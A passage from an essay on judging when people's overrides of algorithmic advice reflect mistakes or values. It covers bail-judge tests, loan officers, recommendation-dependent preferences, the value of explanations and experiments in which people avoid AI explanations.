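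The stricter judge released 80% of the defendants with clean records, and 9% of those released missed court, which accounts for 7.2 of the 14.5 percentage points. That leaves at most 7.3 points for the 20% the judge jailed, so at most 36.5% of them would have missed court. The judge therefore released people with a failure rate of 40% and jailed people with a rate of at most 36.5%, which is inconsistent with using a single threshold.

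The conclusion depends on the comparison with the lenient colleague. Without it, everyone in jail might have been certain to miss court, and the judge could have had superb private information. The conclusion also depends on the exclusion restriction. If the judge may care directly about past records, the judge could have a threshold above 40% for people who have missed court before and one below 36.5% for people who haven't, which would be a strange preference but not a prediction mistake. Rambachan shows that the same holds in general. If the missing outcomes could take any value, the test can never detect a mistake, and if judges may care directly about every characteristic, it can't detect one unless the data rule out useful private information.

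At least 20% of New York judges failed the test from 2008 to 2013, under a range of exclusion restrictions and limits on the missing outcomes. These judges responded too weakly to the difference in risk between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants, and their failures came from decisions about these two extremes. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, stress that such predictions are enormously difficult for everyone, including experienced judges.

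Rambachan tested each judge separately. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges, and he argues that their conclusions therefore depend on every judge weighing missed court dates against jail in the same way for every defendant, and on all judges having equally good private information. Suppose one judge releases people with up to a 40% risk of missing court, and another stops at 20%. Between them, they will release some people at 35% and jail others at 25%. An algorithm with a single threshold can then reduce missed court dates without jailing more people, even though neither judge has misjudged anyone's risk.

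He also simulated using an algorithm to replace decisions made by the judges who failed. His measure of welfare combined the failure rate among released defendants with the share of defendants in jail. When the algorithm replaced only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, welfare never fell, and its worst-case value rose by up to 20%. When it replaced all of these judges' decisions, the result depended on the weights given to the measure's two parts, and for some weights worst-case welfare fell by up to 25%. So a judge who makes systematic mistakes may still make many decisions worth keeping.

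If a judge fails the test, the judge's predictions are inaccurate, the exclusion restriction is wrong, or both. A judge who releases single parents because they are parents may fail without misjudging risk if the evaluator did not include parenthood among the characteristics that can affect the judge's preferences. Similarly, a loan officer who lends to victims of discrimination with a default rate of 25% and refuses seasonal workers with a rate of 22% will fail unless the evaluator has allowed the cause of insecure work to affect the officer's preferences.

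Rambachan suggests choosing the characteristics by following earlier research, following legal or social norms about what ought to matter, or trying several choices and reporting how the results change. Following norms changes the meaning of "mistake", because a judge who knows the risks but deliberately breaks a rule against considering children can then fail a test of prediction. Trying several choices is more useful for interpreting overrides, because it shows how many characteristics a judge would have to care about, and in how much detail, for the decisions to make sense.

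Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a pass shows only that the judge's decisions fit some utility function in the class, and that function may not be the judge's own.

### Telling people what counts

Bail judges at least know what the law tells them to consider, but participants in experiments often know less about their task. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can attribute a low score to bias only if the experiment gives participants the information a rational agent would need to identify the best decision, including the scoring rule. Only 10 of the 39 studies that found fault with people's decisions met this standard.

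In one example, people decide whether to book a flight after seeing its details and a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed. The researcher can convey the probabilities by first showing participants a set of past flights with the predictions and outcomes. But participants also need to know how bad a delay would be for them. Otherwise one may imagine travelling to a wedding and another to a beach, and they may reasonably make different choices about the same flight.

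Once participants have this information, the researcher can look for the cause of a low score. Jessica Hullman lists four possibilities in her blog post on the work. People may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise their beliefs incorrectly, or fail to choose the best action given what they believe. She warns that a test for any of these also tests whether participants understood the task.

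All four are errors, but a low score can also reflect a value. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a finding of bias. A surgeon's refusal to operate is no evidence of bias if she doesn't know that the hospital scores her only on survival, and even if she does know, she may be refusing out of concern for the patient's speech.

The surgeon also needs to know what the model was built to maximise. If she doesn't know that it maximises only survival, she may assume that its recommendation already accounts for the loss of speech, and follow a recommendation she would otherwise reject. Telling her the model's objective may be more useful than telling her which features of the case most affected the recommendation.

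### Preferences that the recommendation creates

A recommendation can also change what a decision is worth to the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people as personally worse off if they go against the advice and turn out to be wrong. A judge may fear the repercussions of releasing someone whom the algorithm recommended jailing, and a doctor may fear an audit. People may also feel a loss more strongly when following the recommendation would have avoided it.

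In the surgeon's version of the model, failing to operate on a patient who would have done well costs c₁, and operating on one who does badly costs c₂. The surgeon pays an extra d₁ for wrongly refusing when the model said to operate, and an extra d₂ for wrongly operating when it said not to. She operates if the risk of a bad result, given everything she knows, is no higher than a threshold:

- with no recommendation, c₁ / (c₁ + c₂);
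- after advice not to operate, c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + d₂);
- after advice to operate, (c₁ + d₁) / (c₁ + c₂ + d₁).

Let c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3, d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 2. She then operates if the risk is below 25% with no recommendation, about 17% after advice not to operate and 40% after advice to operate. Suppose she puts a patient's risk at 20%, having already counted the model's advice as evidence. Without the extra penalty, the expected loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from operating and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from refusing, so she should operate. But if the model has advised against it, her own expected loss from operating is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so she refuses.

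The model therefore predicts too few overrides. The surgeon follows advice that she should reject given her private information, and the patient loses the benefit of what she knows. An evaluator who sees her follow the advice can't conclude that she agrees with it. The motive can also encourage overrides, as with the surgeon who wants to prove that the hospital needs her, but McLaughlin and Spiess consider only extra downsides to going against the advice.

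By definition, a surgeon's full values include her fear of blame. But the hospital created this fear by issuing a recommendation and can often remove it, unlike her concern for a patient's speech. McLaughlin and Spiess judge decision quality by c₁ and c₂ alone.

An explanation might make an override easier to defend. If the surgeon can write in her notes that the model's advice was based on her inexperience and that a senior colleague assisted, she has a defence should the patient do badly. d₂ then returns to zero, and she operates at a risk of 20%. An experimenter who saw the override appear along with the explanation might think the explanation had changed her beliefs or appealed to her values, when it had only made her less afraid.

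McLaughlin and Spiess propose changing the recommendations instead. If people are reluctant to overrule advice to take the safe option, the algorithm should give that advice less often. It could also return "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the decision maker learns the risk is intermediate and can act on their own information without having to overrule a recommendation. A system that normally shows risk scores can withhold those that are least informative about which action is better. This loses some information but may improve decisions overall.

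### Loan officers who overruled a model

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied overrides at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided on all applications. After a cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, the system rejected more applicants than the company wanted, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions. Each officer receives the system's report, which recommends approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

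The sample contains about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The system had recommended denial for 60.9% of them. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.51% interest, while the system proposed 126,947 yuan at 18.15%. Chen and colleagues estimated the profit each loan would have made on the system's terms and subtracted it from the profit on the officer's terms. As a percentage of the money lent, the mean difference was −0.495% and the median was 0.020%. The officers did better on 52.11% of the loans, but some large losses pulled the average down.

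We can't tell from these figures whether officers were right to overrule a denial. The system proposes terms even when it recommends denial, so for those loans the figures compare two versions of the loan, not lending with refusing. Chen and colleagues also had to assume that borrowers would have repaid the same proportion on the system's terms, although its loans were smaller and more expensive. When they replaced the system's interest rate on denied loans with the average rate officers had charged the month before, their conclusions about when officers add value stayed the same. The sample also leaves out everyone the officers turned down.

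The study is more informative about why officers departed from the recommendations, because they wrote comments on their decisions. One officer wrote that a client's son was willing to help with the interest payments. Others discussed a borrower's customers and suppliers, or explained a lawsuit. Officers did better relative to the system when their comments were longer or contained facts like these, which suggests that some of them had useful private information.

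Loan officers did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower or to the employee who brought in the application, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they might have wanted to meet a weekly target. An officer who approves a friend's loan is also acting on a value the model leaves out, since friendship is not part of the company's profit.

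Error seems to have mattered too. The officers did worse on applications from industries they didn't know, at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. When Chen and colleagues put all their measures into one analysis, complexity and fatigue accounted for 38% of its explanatory power, compared with 14% for personal connections and targets and 10% for the information in the comments. None of the measures was designed to detect officers who gave up profit out of fairness or sympathy, so we can't tell from the study how common they were.

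In July 2024, the company began to explicitly consider default rates when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, personal connections and Friday targets did less damage to profit, while complexity and fatigue did more. We would expect this if some officers had knowingly approved bad loans and others had been making mistakes, because a change in rewards can discourage favours but doesn't make a tired officer more alert. However, the comparison is between two halves of a year at one company, and other things may also have changed.

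### A test for values

Court and loan records leave the risk and the reason for it uncertain, but an experimenter can control both. Suppose loan officers see applicants whom a model has rejected. As in the earlier example, a repaid loan earns the bank 10 and a default costs it 40, so lending breaks even at a default rate of 20%. The test could go as follows.

1. Before the officers see any applicants, they state how much expected profit they would give up to lend to someone whose insecure work is due to discrimination, to seasonal employment or to various other causes.
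2. They learn how the bank scores their decisions. They then see rejected applicants with a stated default rate and a stated reason. The experimenter varies the reason at random while holding the default rate fixed, and tells the officers so.
3. For each applicant, they give their own estimate of the default rate as well as a decision. The experimenter pays for the estimates with a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe.
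4. For some applicants, they see the default rate and the reason but no recommendation.

An officer who has said a loan to a victim of discrimination is worth an extra 4 should make such loans up to a default rate of 28%, where the expected loss is also 4, but should stop at 20% for seasonal workers. If the decisions follow this pattern and the officer's estimates of the default rate don't change with the reason, the overrides express the value the officer recorded.

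If the officer's risk estimates change with the reason, the officer believes that the reason is evidence about risk. In this experiment that belief is wrong, because the experimenter has set the risk. At a real bank it could be private information, and the evaluator would have to check it against repayments. If the officer lends to the same kinds of applicant when there is no recommendation but refuses them when the model recommends refusal, the recommendation is creating a preference. An officer who lends to one victim of discrimination at 30% risk and refuses another at 22% fails Rambachan's test if nothing else about the two applicants matters to the officer, because no value placed on such loans can explain both decisions.

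The first step has two weaknesses. People may exaggerate their concern for fairness when they have nothing to lose by it, and once they have stated a value, they may act on it just to be consistent. The experimenter can address the first problem by making some of the stated trade-offs count for real money, and the second by asking only half of the officers to state their values and comparing how the two halves decide.

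The physics student would be harder to test, because she may never have thought about what she would give up to oppose mistreatment until she heard about the department. Her decision to enrol could reflect a value she has just discovered or a burst of anger, and there is no earlier record of her values to check it against. An adviser could wait a week for any anger to pass, then show her the same odds of regret and ask her again.

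## What is an explanation worth when the missing values are unknown?

The designer of a lending system has to decide whether it will show officers its reasons, usually before anyone has tested what those officers care about. The designer may have only a rough idea of how many officers would give up profit for fairness, and how much they would give up. One option is to assign probabilities to the values officers might hold and average the explanation's worth over them.

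### Averaging over possible values

Let θ stand for a type of decision maker, w_θ for that type's full values, and P(θ) for the designer's probability of facing that type. If W_θ is the average score on w_θ of the decisions that type θ makes, the explanation is worth

Σ P(θ) [ W_θ(with explanation) − W_θ(without explanation) ].

Each type decides by its own values, and the designer scores its decisions by those same values. To predict the effect on the measured objective, the designer scores the same decisions on u.

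In the loan example, types differ only in v, the value an officer puts on each loan to a victim of discrimination, in units of $100. Suppose the designer thinks v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5. The half of the officers with v below 2.5 gain nothing from the explanation. The other half gain v/2 − 1.25, or 0.625 on average, so the expected gain across all officers is 0.3125 per rejected applicant. The bank's score falls by 1.25 when the officer is in the upper half, so the expected loss in score is 0.625.

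Now suppose v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Half of the officers have v above 5, where the explanation raises the bank's score, and only a quarter have v between 2.5 and 5, where it lowers the score. The officers' expected gain rises to 0.78125, and the bank expects to gain 0.3125. So a designer who doesn't know how strongly officers feel can't predict even the direction of the measured effect. The designer can more safely predict the direction of the effect on w, because no term in the sum can be negative if the officers meet the conditions of Good's theorem.

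The designer can't find the average gain by calculating the gain for an officer with average values. When v runs from 0 to 5, an officer with the average value, v = 2.5, gains nothing from the explanation, although officers gain 0.3125 on average. When v runs from 0 to 10, an officer with the average value, v = 5, gains 1.25, which is higher than the average gain.

The formula also adds one person's gains to another's, so it needs a common scale. Here the scale is the bank's expected profit, and v is how much of that profit an officer would give up. But an officer may have a high v because they care a lot about discrimination or because they care very little about the bank. A designer might reasonably object that the sum counts both as large gains.

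Reading an explanation also takes time. If that time is worth 0.5 per applicant and v runs from 0 to 5, showing the explanation to every officer loses 0.1875 on average. If officers can choose whether to open it, only those with v above 3.5 will open it, and the average becomes a gain of 0.1125. This works even if the designer doesn't know the officers' values, as long as each officer knows their own.

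### A speaker who does not know the listener's decision

Philosophers of explanation have a similar problem when they ask what makes one true answer to a "why" question better than another. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge an answer by how much it raises the listener's expected reward from later choices, compared with not hearing it. If the speaker is unsure which decision the listener faces, she weights the reward for each possible decision by how likely that decision is, then adds up the results. This is the designer's formula with decision problems in place of types.

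In the main example, a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob asks Alice why. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone causes them, drought alone does, it takes both, or either is enough. His own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. Replacing it scores 0 in every case. Keeping it scores 1 if drought alone causes fires and −1 otherwise.

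In fact, a fire takes both a thatched roof and a drought. Alice can truthfully say "because the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought", and each answer rules out one of the four possibilities. Harding and colleagues conclude that the answer about the roof is more useful, because Bob's decision depends on whether thatch causes fires.

Their conclusion holds only if the listener makes mistakes. Before Alice says anything, keeping the roof has an expected score of −0.5, so a Bob who always chose the best action would replace it. He would also replace it after either answer, so neither answer would be worth anything to him. Harding and colleagues allow for a less reliable Bob, who is more likely to choose an action the better it looks. If we set their measure of his reliability to 1 and let him take each answer literally, his expected score is about −0.38 with no answer, −0.27 after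 the answer about the roof and −0.42 after the answer about the drought. The answer about the drought, though true, leaves him worse off than silence because it rules out the possibility that thatch alone is to blame.

Bob might instead be thinking of moving away from the drought, a decision with mirror-image payoffs. If Alice thinks the two decisions are equally likely, either answer scores −0.34, which is better than the −0.38 for silence. If she thinks there is a three-quarters chance that he is thinking about his roof, the answer about the roof scores −0.31 and the answer about the drought does no better than silence. If Bob already knows that droughts cause fires, she should tell him about the roof even if she thinks the two decisions are equally likely.

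Harding and colleagues also consider a Bob who wants his house to burn down so that he can claim the insurance. He should keep his roof in exactly the cases where an honest Bob should replace it. If Alice can't tell which Bob she is talking to, the roof is still the better thing to mention, because both decisions depend on it. Advice to replace the roof would suit only one of them. So when values are unknown, a speaker may be able to choose a useful fact without knowing what the listener will do with it. (Whether she ought to help an insurance fraudster is another matter.)

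Yang, Yoder and Zentefis (2025), in *Explaining Models*, reach a similar conclusion about recommendations. If the recommender knows the decision maker's payoffs, a recommendation is worth as much as a full understanding of the model, and it takes no effort to interpret. A recommendation may be worth less if it has to serve people with different preferences, or one person with private information.

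Often the speaker can't list the possible decisions. Harding and colleagues suggest that she then prepare the listener for a "manipulation game", in which he picks one factor to change and scores a point if changing it would reverse the fact he asked about. This is a sensible default for someone who wants control over an outcome, but it can miss what a loan officer cares about. Suppose that discrimination and seasonal employment each make work insecure, and the model rejects everyone whose work is insecure. Changing job security always reverses the model's decision, but removing discrimination reverses a rejection only if the applicant's work isn't also seasonal. Job security is therefore the better factor to pick in the game, so the speaker would cite insecure work and have no reason to mention discrimination.

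### Worst cases

A designer who doesn't trust any probabilities over values can look for conclusions that hold whatever the values are. Recomputing a signal's worth at every threshold sometimes produces such conclusions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used this method to compare five image models that predict heart problems from chest X-rays. At every threshold they tested, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, one model was the most informative and another the least. By these estimates, a hospital could choose the best of the five without asking its doctors how they weigh a missed illness against a false alarm.

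This method can represent a loan officer who cares why an applicant is a bad risk only if the designer adds the reason for the rejection to the states and also lets v vary. But the worst case is then an officer with v below 2.5, to whom the explanation is worth nothing. If providing the explanation has any drawback, a designer who looks only at the worst case will withhold it from everyone, including officers who would gain a lot from it.

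A less extreme rule is to choose the policy whose largest possible mistake is smaller. If the explanation causes a loss of 0.5, giving it wastes at most 0.5. Withholding it forgoes up to 0.75, because an officer with v = 5 would have gained 1.25 before subtracting the loss. This rule therefore favours giving the explanation, whereas averaging over v from 0 to 5 favours withholding it. I don't expect designers to agree on a rule, but averaging makes better use of evidence about how common each value is, such as officers' stated trade-offs. If the designer knows only the range, comparing the possible mistakes at least avoids basing the policy solely on the officer with the lowest v.

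The best-known negative result in *Explaining Models* concerns a different worst case. The decision maker in that paper has a known utility function but faces a model too complicated to understand. An explanation replaces it with a simpler one, such as a linear formula with a fixed number of coefficients. Yang and colleagues prove two contrasting results:

- If the decision maker cares about the average payoff over all cases, a least-squares approximation can be as good as understanding the model itself. For this to hold, the features of a case and the model's output must contribute to the payoff separately.
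- If the decision maker cares only about the worst payoff over all cases and all models that fit the explanation, no explanation of this kind is any better than none.

The negative result follows because a finite list of coefficients is compatible with infinitely many models. For almost any case, some of those models produce any given output. An officer might learn that predicted risk falls by an average of half a percentage point with each extra month in a job, but the model could still predict certain default for applicants with exactly 19 months. Adding more coefficients doesn't help. Yang and colleagues show that the same problem can affect someone who prepares for the worst of a range of probability distributions over cases, if the range is varied enough.

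The positive result's guarantee can also fail if the approximation comes from a sample of cases that differs even slightly from the full population.

We can't learn much from either result about officers whose values are unknown. The worst case is over models and inputs, so the designer would still have to decide how to treat different utility functions. The decision maker in these results also picks one action for all cases, as a regulator does when setting a rule for self-driving cars. A loan officer, however, decides about one applicant at a time and may need to know only why the model rejected that person. Yang and colleagues say the negative result depends on treating every well-behaved function as a possible model. If the officer knew, for example, that predicted risk never rises with time in a job, an explanation might be useful even in the worst case.

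### People who are unsure of their own values

Letting officers choose whether to open an explanation works only if they know what they want. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot dropped this assumption in *Adaptive Utility* (1975). Their decision maker is unsure of parts of their own utility function, assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and revises those probabilities after experiencing the results of a choice. An early choice can then be worth making because it teaches the person about their own preferences.

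Suppose a loan officer thinks v is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and would learn which by making one loan to a victim of discrimination and seeing how much it mattered to them. The expected value of v is 2, so this loan scores −0.5 on the officer's best estimate of w. If the officer will see only one such applicant, refusing is better. But if there is a second, the officer has an even chance of learning that v is 4 and then gaining 1.5 on the next loan. The expected gain of 0.75 outweighs the initial loss, so the officer should make the first loan.

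The officer can run this experiment only if an explanation identifies which applicants are victims of discrimination. For these two applicants, the explanation is worth 0.25 in total, but it would be worth nothing to an officer who was certain that v was 2. The bank expects to lose 3.75. An evaluator who had asked the officer for a value of v beforehand would also misclassify the first loan as an error, because the officer's best guess was too low to justify the loan.

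Good's theorem can cover this kind of uncertainty if we treat v as part of the unknown state. Then a message about one's own values, like a message about the weather, can't lower expected utility. But the message has to reveal values the person already had. If learning about the mistreatment of women makes a student care about something she was indifferent to before, there is no single w for comparing her decisions. She may lose by her old values and gain by her new ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

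An adviser can ask people about their preferences instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr estimated the value of asking each question. Their program begins with a probability distribution over utility functions, based on what earlier people have said they want. It asks the question whose answer is expected to improve the decision most, updates the distribution, and stops when further questions are unlikely to make much difference. They applied it to choices about prenatal testing, where patients differ in how they feel about a miscarriage or the birth of a child with a serious condition. A full interview about such outcomes would be long and distressing.

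By the same reasoning, a question about values is worth nothing for the loan designer's decision unless some answer would change what the designer does. Suppose again that v is anywhere from 0 to 5 and the explanation costs 0.5 per applicant. Asking officers whether v is above 1 would be useless, because the designer would withhold the explanation after either answer. Asking whether v is above 3.5 would be worth 0.1125, the same as letting officers choose for themselves.

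Such questions can reveal the explanation. If a counsellor asks a student how much risk of regret she would accept to oppose the mistreatment of women, the student may well guess what the counsellor knows about the physics department. If an officer has never thought about how discrimination affects employment, the designer can't ask about v without raising the subject.

### Possibilities that nobody has considered

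An officer who thinks discrimination is an unlikely explanation for a rejection, with a 1% chance, can still work out what it would be worth to know. But if the officer has never thought of discrimination, they can't include it among the messages that an explanation might contain, and so can't calculate the value of asking for one.

Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't help here, because evidence can never raise a probability from zero. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed an alternative in their 2013 paper "Reverse Bayesianism". Under this approach, people who become aware of new possibilities shift probability to them but keep the relative likelihoods of the old ones. Suppose an officer thinks 60% of rejections are due to a short credit history and 40% to seasonal work, then learns that discrimination is a third possible cause. If the officer gives discrimination 20%, the others should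 fall to 48% and 32%, which preserves their ratio of three to two.

The rule doesn't determine whether the new possibility should get 20% or some other share. The shares also depend on whether the officer has discovered an extra cause or found that an old category was too broad. If the officer had been counting everyone with insecure work as seasonal, discrimination should take its share from that 40%, and credit history should stay at 60%. Karni and Vierø have a version of their rule for this kind of splitting. But no rule about beliefs can supply v. The officer has to work out how much the discovery matters to them, perhaps in the few minutes before a decision is due.

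Information can also do harm in this situation. The economist Spyros Galanis has shown that it can have negative value for an agent who is unaware of some possibilities, even in a decision that involves nobody else. This could happen in a variant of the loan example. Suppose the explanation mentions discrimination only if the applicant has taken a former employer to court, and legal costs raise these applicants' default rate to 30%. The officer has never thought about legal costs and assumes the rate is 25%, as it is for the rejected group as a whole.

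Without the explanation, an officer with v = 4 refuses everyone and scores 0. With it, the officer lends to the applicants it identifies, expecting each loan to score 1.5 on w. But at a default rate of 30%, each loan scores −5 on u and −1 on w, so the explanation lowers the officer's score by 0.5 per rejected applicant. An officer who had thought of the legal costs would have refused these applicants and lost nothing. The unaware officer would eventually learn from repayment records that something was wrong, but not what it was.

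In *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, Felin raises a more general doubt about using data about others to estimate what a person wants. His argument, developed with Mari Sako and Jessica Hullman, concerns decisions that are forward-looking, individual and idiosyncratic, take a lot of reasoning, and require people to act in the world to produce new data. According to the abstract of his talk on the subject, such decisions call for a first-person point of view that population-level data can't model, and people should not delegate them to AI.

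The physics student's decision seems to fit. She may enrol because she plans to change the department, and nobody can tell from earlier students' regret whether her plan will work. If so, the designer's P(θ) is suspect, because it comes from people who faced a different choice. The counsellor's recommendation is less useful to her for the same reason. The fact about the department may be more useful, since she can take it into account in her plan.

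I think the conclusion is too strong if it means population data has no place in such decisions. Most students who enrol probably expect their own case to be different, and the regret rate is a useful check on that expectation. Software also doesn't have to rely on averages alone. Chajewska and her colleagues designed a program that started with what earlier patients wanted and then collected answers from the current patient. Felin's criteria are more persuasive as a guide to who should make the final decision than as a reason to ignore the odds.

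### What different explanations can reveal

So far, the explanation has contained the fact the officer cares about. Most explanation methods provide other information, and a designer who doesn't know people's values has to choose among these methods.

| Kind of explanation | An example | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Eight months in the current job" counted most against the applicant | Why the applicant has been there for only eight months |
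| Training objective | The model maximises five-year survival | Which facts about this patient mattered |
| Counterfactual | The model would have advised operating if the surgeon had done 20 such operations | What the model was built to achieve |

Feature weights help a reader apply a value only when the reader cares about a feature itself, or about something they know about it. They worked for the surgeon because her own inexperience was one of the features. The loan officer also needed to know why the applicant had been in the job for such a short time. That reason wouldn't have been enough by itself either, because the officer would not have known whether job tenure contributed to the rejection. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the state depends on whether two random digits match, so one digit gives no information about the state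 until it is combined with the other, and then the two determine it. A designer who tests explanations one at a time can therefore undervalue them.

The training objective is the same for every patient, so it contains no information about who will survive. Explaining it can still be valuable, even if the designer doesn't know what each patient values. Suppose a throat cancer operation adds ten percentage points to five-year survival but takes away patients' speech, and patients are equally likely to value speech at anything from 0 to 20 points of survival. A surgeon who wrongly believes that the model already accounts for speech will operate on all of them. If she learns that its objective includes only survival, the half of her patients who value speech at more than ten points will decline. Averaged over all patients, the explanation is worth 2.5 points to them, while measured survival falls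 by five.

Counterfactuals are good at revealing private information and new options. A surgeon who is told that the model would have advised operating if she were more experienced may think of asking a senior colleague to assist or of referring the patient, neither of which was in the model's description of the problem. A counterfactual can also mislead about values by making the factor that is easiest to change look like the most important reason. For example, the loan applicant would have been approved with two more years in the same job, but that is a poor description of why the application was rejected.

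Most of the evidence comparing these types concerns the measured objective. In their medical example, Guo and colleagues tested two methods that score features, LIME and SHAP, against two that show a similar patient. One showed the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the other showed the most similar patient with a different prediction, a kind of counterfactual. The similar patients carried more information about the disease. It is less clear whether similar cases also help people more. In the study of deceptive hotel reviews, similar cases raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, slightly less than highlighted words did, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

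Explanations can also be tailored to what the reader is missing. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities*, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to guess house prices and then revise their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. One version of the explanation highlighted the features through which the prediction added most to what people already knew. The researchers had disguised two features so that people couldn't interpret them. When the model used these features, highlighting cut the error in people's guesses by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary feature weights. When the model didn't use them, highlighting cut the error by only 5.3 points, compared with 6.2 for ordinary weights and 6.3 for no explanation. Tailoring helped when the prediction gave people new information, but seems to have hindered them when it added little.

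To tailor an explanation to people's values, the designer would need to know those values. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) deals with a case where this is plausible, in which a regulator oversees a complex lending model but can see only a simple description of it. Descriptions aimed at the source of the disagreement between lender and regulator work better than descriptions of how the model behaves on average. For example, if the regulator is concerned that the model treats two groups differently, the description should focus on that difference, even if it leaves out the features that matter most to the typical prediction.

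The designer of a tool for many loan officers rarely knows what each officer cares about. Stating the training objective is a reasonable start, because it is easy and doesn't require guessing. Officers who notice that the objective leaves out something important can then ask for the relevant facts. An officer who has never thought about discrimination won't ask about it, so the designer still has to decide whether to mention it.

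## What do experiments show when explanations reveal facts people care about?

An explanation that mentions discrimination can change who gets a loan. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the Harvard economist Alex Chan asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private American lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. An AI system predicted borrowers' risk of default and penalised those who were female or not white. Participants who learned this from an explanation were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit.

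Chan also tested whether people want such an explanation. When participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance.

### Two borrowers and the reason for a rating

Each participant saw the profiles of two unemployed borrowers, including their race and gender. The AI had rated one low risk and the other high risk. Under Chan's preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), participants could accept the recommendation and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people and tie pay to repayment for half of them. The bonus was either a fixed $0.50 or $1 that depended on repayment, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the results by the online research library Altiorem.

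If Chan drew a participant's response at random, it would determine what happened to the two borrowers. He planned to exclude anyone who failed a question about this rule.

Some participants read only a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk. Others also saw how much the high-risk borrower's finances contributed to the rating, or how much finances, race and gender contributed. Chan calculated the contributions with SHAP, which averages the difference a feature makes to the prediction over all combinations of the other features.

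When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised the predicted risk, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. Altiorem also reports this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% of participants to about 26%. Most participants still went along with the AI.

The participants already knew each borrower's race and gender from the profiles, and they learned from the explanation that the AI had used these facts. Some might have concluded that the AI's predictions were unreliable, in which case their overrides would reflect a belief about risk. But Chan had also paid participants to estimate how the loans would perform, and the effect was the same after he accounted for these estimates. This is good evidence that participants made most of the extra overrides because they objected to the AI's reasons.

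The experiment is weaker evidence of how much people cared about equal treatment. An override cost participants with fixed pay nothing, so their decisions show that they preferred equal treatment when the lender bore the risk.

### Declining a free explanation

About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option. These figures come from *Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article about the December 2025 version of the paper. Participants whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction than those with fixed pay, but they were also 8.8 percentage points (19.5%) more likely to avoid the explanation. This implies that about 54% of them avoided it, compared with about 45% of participants with fixed pay.

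The gap was about 10 points when Chan made clear that the explanation could involve race and gender. It shrank when he presented the explanation as purely financial. In another version, he replaced race and gender in the profiles with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, and the gap almost vanished. If people with money at stake simply disliked reading explanations, they would have avoided the ones about phone numbers too.

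By Good's theorem, free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who then chooses well, so nobody should have a reason to avoid it. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) found a simpler case of people avoiding free information. Participants chose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. Option A always paid the chooser $6 and option B always paid the chooser $5, but the stranger's payment depended on the version of the game.

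| | Conflicting interests | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for you, $1 for the stranger | $6 for you, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for you, $5 for the stranger | $5 for you, $1 for the stranger |

When people knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% chose option B and gave up a dollar. Other participants knew only their own payments. Their interests were equally likely to conflict with the stranger's or not, and they could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 44% didn't click. In this group, only 38% of those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's chose option B.

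To see why this is odd, suppose someone values each dollar of their own at 1 and each dollar the stranger receives at a.

1. If they know that interests conflict, they should choose B when 5 + 5a is greater than 6 + a, so when a is above ¼.
2. If they don't click, they should choose A, which is worth 6 + 3a on average, compared with 5 + 3a for B.
3. If they click, they can choose B when interests conflict and A when they don't. This is worth ½(5 + 5a) + ½(6 + 5a) = 5.5 + 5a.
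4. Clicking is therefore better than not clicking when 5.5 + 5a is greater than 6 + 3a, so again when a is above ¼.

Everyone who would choose B with full information should therefore click. That is about three-quarters of people, but only 56% clicked. The groups were small, but the fall from 74% to 38% is hard to explain if people care only about who gets what. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly because they don't want to appear unfair, to themselves or to others. Not knowing the stranger's payment gives them an excuse, or moral wiggle room.

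A similar calculation predicts who should avoid Chan's explanations. Suppose that following the AI raises a participant's expected bonus by g. With probability p, the explanation will reveal that race or gender counted against a borrower, and following the AI after learning this would cost the participant k in guilt. Someone who doesn't look follows the AI and gains g. Someone who looks also gains g if the explanation turns out to be innocuous. If it doesn't, they can follow the AI and gain g − k, or override it and gain nothing. On average, looking costs them

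p × min(g, k).

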